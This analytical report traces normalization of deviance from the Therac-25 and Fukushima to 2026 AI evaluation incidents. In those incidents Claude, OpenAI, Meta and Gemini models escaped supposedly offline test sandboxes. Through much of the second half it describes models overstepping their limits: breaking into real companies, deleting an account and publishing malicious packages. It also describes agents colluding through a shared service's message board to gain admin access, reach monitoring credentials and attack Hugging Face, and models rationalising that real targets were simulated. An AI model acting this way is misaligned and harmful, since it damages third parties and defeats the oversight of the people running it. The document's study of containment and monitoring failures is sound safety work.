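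Both accounts are easy to fit to an accident once it has happened. Investigators look for waived rules and unheeded warnings, and any large organisation will have some. Suppose that 90% of the organisations that have an accident show signs of drift, but so do 85% of those that don't. If 1 organisation in 100 has an accident in a given year, one that shows the signs has a 1.06% chance, barely above the 1% average. If only 10% of the accident-free organisations showed them, the chance would be about 8%. Case studies of accidents can't be used to distinguish these two situations, because they leave out the organisations that had no accident. The same caution applies to OpenAI's remark that, in hindsight, early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

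To test drift fairly, researchers would choose their measures in advance, such as the number of open waivers or the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss. They would score many organisations without knowing which later had accidents, then compare the scores with the accident records. Serious accidents are rare, so the study would have to be very large or count lesser incidents instead. An easier test is to track one organisation's waivers through a long period without accidents. If drift occurs, the number of waivers should rise, so a steady number would be evidence against it. Dillon and Tinsley's experiment supports one part of the explanation, that near misses lead people to make riskier choices, but it concerns individuals making a decision in an exercise, whereas Vaughan and Rasmussen describe institutions over years.

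### Does the idea fit AI products?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He focuses on agents built on large language models, and especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Rehberger argues that developers must put security controls after a model's output because the output is untrustworthy, but he sees companies letting it trigger consequential actions instead. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and over time companies lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time."

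In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

Rehberger has good reason to say that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The inference is even weaker for AI products than it was for the shuttle, where the danger was hot gas leaking through a joint, because attackers can study a product and choose when to attack. They may leave it alone until it has enough users to be worth the trouble, so a year without attacks before then is little evidence that the following year will be safe.

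The comparison fits less well in other ways. NASA had a written standard that allowed no erosion, and a record of flights that departed from it. Many AI companies never had a comparable standard for agents, so a product without proper controls may never have had them. The companies also acknowledge the danger, since Rehberger points out that they warn customers that an agent might compromise their systems. A company that ships a product with such a warning has accepted the risk or passed it on to the customer. Rehberger allows for this when he writes that developers either don't know about the problem or are accepting the deviance. To show normalization in Vaughan's sense, he would need a company's records over time, with a rule at the start and a series of exceptions that became the new rule.

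### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine sold by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts these accidents using lawsuits and government files. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took a beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could severely burn a patient.

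An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if something was out of place. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and gave much of the job to software. Its hazard analysis of March 1983 apparently covered only hardware failures. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and wrote that any remaining ones were "not included". It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the omitted software errors mattered would have made both figures irrelevant.

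The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him three days later that it could not. The physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a normal dose of about 200.

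Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator told it to proceed, as operators routinely did, but it kept stopping, five times in all. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch and redesigned the part. It told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", while admitting to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be certain of the cause. The hospital's consultant and the Canadian regulator both asked for an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at that stage.

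In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL wrote to the hospital that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not believed the machine could be at fault because its safety had been improved by a factor of 100,000. AECL had worked out that figure for a suspected switch fault, and it helped to end the inquiry into a different injury.

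The next accident happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator quickly corrected a typing mistake, then the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed far too small a dose. She resumed the treatment. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she did not know that the patient was already trying to get up. An AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The company suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the same operator saw the same message while treating another patient. Both men died of their overdoses.

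This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked out with the operator what she had done. They found that editing the prescription fast enough produced the fault. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him that the edits had to be fast. The last accident, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software error.

The operators had some reason to trust the machine. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. Harmless stoppages were common, and a therapist at another site reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The beam was also so intense that it overloaded the machine's dose detectors, which misled staff by giving a low reading.

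The Therac-20 is close to a control group for the Tyler accidents. A physicist in Chicago found that it contained the same software error that caused them. New students kept triggering the error through clumsy editing, but the only result was blown fuses, because the hardware prevented the beam from turning on.

AECL removed a protection that the previous model had, which left the Therac-25 with no independent check on its software. After the first accident, though, the main failure was that AECL dismissed warnings, and its own letter supports the charge that it treated the failure as impossible. As Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, and little is known about how AECL developed the software. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming any single cause.

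The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware shutdown that worked independently of the software and a device that showed the turntable's position. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the added protections would prevent a catastrophe. Not all engineers learned this lesson. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

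### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded the plant's own electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, the cores of three reactors overheated and melted. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that a major factor was a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". The plants' operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. In slides on the report, the IAEA (2016) adds that everyone concerned "shared and mutually reinforced this belief". (The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 described a similar belief among those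 responsible for its safety case.)

The belief shaped how the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), prepared for emergencies. Its emergency plans assumed that AC power would return promptly and that batteries and compressed air would always be available. Its staff had no training for a long blackout. Its risk studies left out flooding, although in 1991 a corroded pipe had leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour into a room that housed one reactor's emergency power system. The generators and switchgear stayed in the basement. When the tsunami flooded the plant, three levels of defence in depth failed at once.

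Some of the evidence for this dates from before the accident, so it isn't all hindsight. In 2007 an IAEA review mission recorded that Japan had no legal regulations for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because the country considered its plants "adequately safe". The mission suggested that Japan develop some, but nothing further came of it. A peculiarly Japanese belief can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, TEPCO's approach to emergency planning was typical of international practice at the time.

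The investigators found no sign that the shaking had damaged the plant's main safety features, and they credit this to Japan's cautious approach to earthquakes. General carelessness therefore does not explain why the same organisations failed to allow a comparable margin for floods.

TEPCO's own beliefs about a giant wave are less clear. Japanese scientists had not thought a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although similar ones had struck comparable regions elsewhere. TEPCO had nevertheless raised its tsunami estimates and made some changes to the plant after 2002. It had also run a trial calculation with a newer model of where earthquakes might start, and the result was close to the flood levels of 2011. When the wave arrived, TEPCO was still evaluating the matter and had added no further protection. Since TEPCO had calculated the height of such a wave, it had not ruled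 one out, so the IAEA's "unthinkable" describes the general attitude in Japan better than the views of everyone at TEPCO.

The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry was harsher in 2012, calling the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. It also reported that regulators had told operators they need not consider a long blackout because one was unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. On this account, people knew of the danger and had reasons not to act on it.

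Before the Fukushima accident, nobody had carried out checks such as a risk study that included flooding, and an old judgement about tsunamis stayed in force after better estimates existed. Japan's rules allowed that judgement to stand because the ten-yearly safety reviews did not require operators to reassess external hazards. Under a regulator set up in 2012, operators must now re-evaluate the safety of their reactors and submit the results within six months of each periodic inspection.

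## Test environments that were believed to be offline

When Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills in 2026, it assumed that the test machines had no internet connection, much as TEPCO had assumed in its emergency planning that AC power would soon return. Irregular, a startup that tests models for several leading AI companies, had built the environments, and Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected, and in seven test runs Claude models used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

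All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The results help the developer judge how much damage an attacker could do with the model.

### Seven runs, four incidents

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish the task, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found the open connection, entered a machine belonging to an outside party, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

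Four of the seven runs are one incident involving Claude Opus 4.7. The company Irregular had invented for the exercise turned out to have nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag in the intended target, the model found the real company's website and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to reach that firm's live database.

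The last incident involved an unreleased research model. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model came across other organisations' machines and gained access to one of them before it stopped.

The models drew different conclusions about whether these targets were real. The early Opus 4.6 thought they were part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to an outside party in only 1% of its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, it said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions went beyond what anyone had permitted.

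Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation. The research model ran a long series of tests and concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays.

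### Were the models simply misled?

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the models behave. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic called their belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models. The September assessment named two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

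The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output that the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the incident.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output looked real, whereas the model in the incident often didn't raise the question. The copies also hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet, and someone with good reason to believe they are in a simulation should need more persuading, though not that much more. Suppose a fair-minded reasoner is 99% sure that the internet is simulated, then sees independent signs that are each twice as likely if it is real. After seven signs, the odds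 favour the real internet by 128 to 99. Seven would be too few for Mythos 5, because its signs weren't fully independent (a good replica would produce many of them at once), but it had far more than seven over nearly 1,900 actions.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had been the model's only reason for acting, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. The model did abandon its original route when a line of output showed unambiguously that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet, although in 22% of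 those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Further proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model had already accepted that. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining engagement was reading rather than tampering. An explicit ban from the operator cut the rate to zero.

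So the false statement in the prompt doesn't fully explain what the models did, and Anthropic was right to revise its first account. The company still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### What depended on "no internet"

Several decisions were harmless only if the test environment was offline. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring, as is normal in a safeguards-off evaluation, but the open internet connection meant that this put outsiders at risk. The prompt told the model as a fact that the environment was offline. It also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, though an offline environment hardly needs them.

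The same is true of smaller choices. If a target shuts down after 24 hours, a model in a closed environment fails the exercise and the testers lose some computing time, but a model in an open environment may look for the target elsewhere, as the research model did. An invented company name that matches a real one is harmless as long as no model can reach the real company. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within its limits.

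Anthropic did not confirm that the internet connection was closed before the tests, did not watch these runs as they happened, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In doing so, it implicitly treated internet access as impossible, though nobody at the company is on record as saying it was. Anthropic's nearest statement of its earlier attitude is that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside it is real.

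In early April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to harden its defences, so general neglect of security doesn't explain this lapse. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and redirected roughly 150 product engineers. Among other things, the company set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, a control that was missing from Irregular's environment. Anthropic writes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so an open connection there was a greater threat to other people than to Anthropic.

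On 31 August the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, and named three others it should have had: explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. Such monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, because Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th. The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

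Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The new live monitors, built after the incidents to detect sandbox escapes, caught the behaviour reliably. An existing monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would therefore have been a poor backup in the Mythos 5 run, because the same mistaken belief about the environment would have made it ineffective too.

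### Looking for past failures

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. This disclosure, rather than any alarm, prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for months before anyone had a reason to look. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

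The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them were bad. Could the earlier practice of reviewing a sample have found them? Suppose that reviewers pick each transcript at random with the same probability f, independently of the others, and always recognise a bad run when they read one. The chance that they miss all six is (1 − f)⁶, so the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)⁶

A 1% sample has about a 6% chance of catching at least one, and a 10% sample has about a 47% chance. Reviewers would have to read about 39% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance.

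| Share reviewed | Transcripts read | Chance of catching at least one | If reviewers recognise only half of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% | 73% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 98% |

Anthropic has not said how large its sample was, so the table can't give its actual chances of catching a run. The table's assumptions are also generous. Four of the six runs came from one exercise, so if reviewers had sampled whole exercises instead of single runs, they would have had three chances instead of six, and a 10% sample would have caught something only 27% of the time. Catching one run would not by itself have exposed the rest. A 10% sample of single runs has about a 1 in 290 chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents, although a team that found one would presumably have looked for more.

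The July review missed the transcripts that included the January incident because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and because it relied on an AI agent to search them in order to save time. Anthropic found those transcripts only while gathering material for an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR. A search limited to runs where people think a failure was possible depends on the kind of belief that had just proved false.

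Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

A random sample of the same size would have had about a 13% chance of including any of the seven bad runs. The scan did much better because by then Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Finding the four known incidents again also served as a positive control, a check on the test procedure that Kaur recommends, but four incidents make a small control. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and more often if its designers had those four in mind. The result makes another incident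 of the same kind unlikely, but it is weak evidence about failures that leave different traces.

### Four laboratories and one supplier

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar in its tests. OpenAI thus learned of a second case of its own because its disclosure about Hugging Face had led Anthropic to check its records and contact Irregular, which supplied both companies. Meta and Google had cases too.

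| Company | Model | Date of the runs | How the company learned | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four Claude models | January 2026 onwards | Its own search | 30 July (fourth incident: 9 September) |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | Not given | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | May 2026 | Not given | 18 September |

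*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an account very similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. The invented target shared its name with a real website, which a model exploited. OpenAI promised to review how it sets expectations for isolation and monitoring in outside tests, but it does not mention making its own check of the connection.

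Meta also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a source who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg rather than to Meta's supplier, and questioned Meta's containment, its real-time anomaly detection, and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

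Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a security exercise. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company in the exercise again had the same name as a real one. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it had accessed a real company.

The public learned of this much later than Google did. Irregular says that it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. On 6 August, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had now all had such an incident, and joked that Gemini needed to catch up. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to the Journal, which Willison quotes, Google had not thought they warranted disclosure, because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it recognised its mistake.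 This judges the incidents by their outcome, but the open connection was the same one that had let other companies' models do damage. For the seven weeks before Google's confirmation, an outsider counting published incidents would have thought Google had a good record.

Assurances from several suppliers, like layers of defence, are worth more than one only if they can fail independently. All four laboratories relied on Irregular, so a fault at that one supplier was enough to expose them all. Its use by competitors therefore gave a laboratory no additional assurance.

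One advantage of sharing a supplier was that once Anthropic found the fault, Irregular could look for it in its other customers' tests. OpenAI learned of the fault within two days. With separate suppliers, each laboratory would have had to find it on its own.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular published its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It says internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that all the public disclosures refer to one underlying issue. Its engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website. The prompt gave the model its target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation.

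The post-mortem concentrates on the shared name and traces the issue to a single test scenario. That leaves much unexplained, since Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one depended on a name. The common factor was the open connection. Irregular also writes that the models believed they were in simulated environments, a view Anthropic abandoned a few weeks later.

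Irregular's explanation of why nobody noticed is more convincing. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks because the model is supposed to attack, and ordinary security tools flag most of this activity. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that catches every bad run and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would send reviewers one real alarm and about 100 false ones for every 10,000 runs. Reviewers who see real cases so rarely are likely to miss some of them.

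A monitor that only detects traffic leaving the environment avoids that difficulty, because it doesn't have to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. If a test is meant to be offline except for the link to the model, any other outgoing connection is a fault, whatever the model is using it for, so false alarms should be rare. Such a monitor would have taken little effort to set up and would have been effective here.

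The simple monitor stops working once testers allow internet access on purpose, and Irregular argues that sometimes they should. It writes that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet. A test without internet access could make a model look less dangerous than it is, and the developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. This is a serious argument for supervised access that everyone involved knows about, but it doesn't justify an open connection in a test whose prompt says there is none.

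Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the connection was deliberate and the laboratories' prompts were wrong about it. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that neither party knew, and with Irregular's use of the word "unintentionally". One anonymous source is weak evidence against two companies speaking on the record. But Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding" as well as a "misconfiguration", and Irregular's first listed lesson is to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers.

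The accounts differ on who was mistaken, but either way, trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run would have exposed the problem. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

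## Warnings discounted before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's test environment would have passed that check. When the company tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, each model worked in a container, an isolated environment that exists for a single run. The container had no direct connection to the internet, so an attempt to open an outside website would have failed. The models got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let the containers use, and then broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

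### A sealed container and a shared service

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report describing how it had designed the environment. The company controlled each container's network connections separately from the container itself, so that a model could have a working computer without internet access. The rules varied with the task. Some runs could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache, while others were supposed to have no internet access.

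Models often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI hosted a commercial package service called Artifactory so that containers would not have to contact those sites directly. The containers could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

The isolation therefore depended on the package service doing nothing for a model except supplying packages. If that assumption was false, a model could reach the internet through the service, even from a perfectly sealed container. OpenAI now acknowledges that blocking direct access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services".

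OpenAI also meant to isolate most agents from one another, but many of them used the same package service with the same login. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the service isn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate or stop them communicating. Agents could leave notes for others to find on what OpenAI calls a message board, and at first they did so without exploiting any flaw.

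Contact between agents matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. On average, about two would get out if the agents were isolated from one another, but if they share a message board, the first to get out can tell the others how to do it.

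The evaluation itself gave agents a reason to look for a way out of the containment. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a program using one particular weakness, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget could keep trying for days, which put far more strain on the containment than solvable tasks would have.

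In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it doesn't describe the tests. A test of a container's own connection would not have shown what the package service could be made to do.

### May and June

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. The agent's internet access was blocked, so it tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent, which needed a missing file, left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet.

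Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team, and its August accounts don't explain what the team concluded, whom it told or what it decided. The accounts describe no countermeasures until July.

The delay was especially harmful because these were training runs. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so a model that completes one by forbidden means can learn to use those means again. When OpenAI later reread the records, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch during one of the runs that produced the model chiefly responsible for the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had also become more common. If someone had acted on the May observation, OpenAI could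 have corrected the training as well as the package service.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

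The responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking test and understood much of what was happening. They seem to have missed the administrator access, since OpenAI first mentions anyone finding it on 5 July. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue the run. The test may have seemed to explain the alert, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack things. That would explain the scanning, but not why it was aimed at OpenAI's own network. The run continued, and the agents kept their access for about nine days.

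### The repair and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it stopped working. The outage led to a much stronger response than the June alert had. On 5 July staff opened a security incident, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Within six hours of opening the incident, they had a rebuilt version running that no longer gave new runs the shared login and that blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to the product's maker on 6 July.

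The response to the break-in was quick, but the responders don't seem to have examined why the agents were working together. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in July, although an internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but not anything the model had learned in training.

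According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. There was some evidence for this, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But three failed attempts show little about a service that tens of thousands of agents were about to use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was looking at them.

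OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues later examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Three hours later, agents had reached the public internet again.

The repair had fixed one flaw, but restarting was safe only if there were no others. Since May, agents had found at least two flaws in the package service, one that let them reach the internet and one that made them administrators. This was a reason to expect a third, although the people in charge of the repair may not have known about the first. OpenAI lists its repairs in detail but doesn't mention anyone trying to break out of the rebuilt service before the restart. It now plans to use its own models to test its isolation continually.

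### Nine days to make the connection

The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no alert of its own during those days. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

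Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI either, and that only a handful considered it. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals could not warn OpenAI unless someone read them.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package service. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so the agents came close to being able to interfere with it. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If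 that rule had applied to the 27 June alert, the run would have stopped that day, because responders had found that the activity was real.

At first, nobody connected the alert of 19 July with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. By then, Hugging Face had brought in the FBI, according to a Reuters account relayed in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

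In an early version of its 21 July public announcement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report supports a narrower claim, because the 19 July alert concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems.

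### Safeguards that OpenAI already had

After the incident, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards it uses elsewhere would have helped.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards | Why it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | They would have flagged the models' high-risk output as unsafe | OpenAI turned them off to measure the models' full ability |
| The instructions and surrounding software used in its products | They can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems | Research evaluations used simpler, generic instructions |
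| Automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | OpenAI had not extended it to these evaluations |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in | It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations |

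Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off the filters, and it may also justify simpler instructions. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't monitor the model's reasoning, because software can read that reasoning and alert a person without changing the model's score. OpenAI writes that this monitoring had historically focused on internal coding rather than research. The monitoring was therefore missing because OpenAI had never extended it to these evaluations, not because OpenAI had relaxed it.

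The safeguards might have worked somewhat less well in practice than the findings in the table suggest. A filter for dangerous hacking output would also flag many ordinary ExploitGym runs, so no one could have concluded from a flag that the models had left the sandbox. OpenAI tested the automatic review on runs from the incident but doesn't report how often the reviewer would have stopped permitted actions.

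The claim about reasoning monitors has a different weakness. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, an advantage no monitor could have had in early July. Even a good monitor helps only if someone acts on its alerts, and on 27 June OpenAI had an accurate alert but let the run continue. If a monitor catches 95% of escapes in time but responders stop the run after only half of those alerts, the chance of preventing the loss is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%.

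### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and that about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

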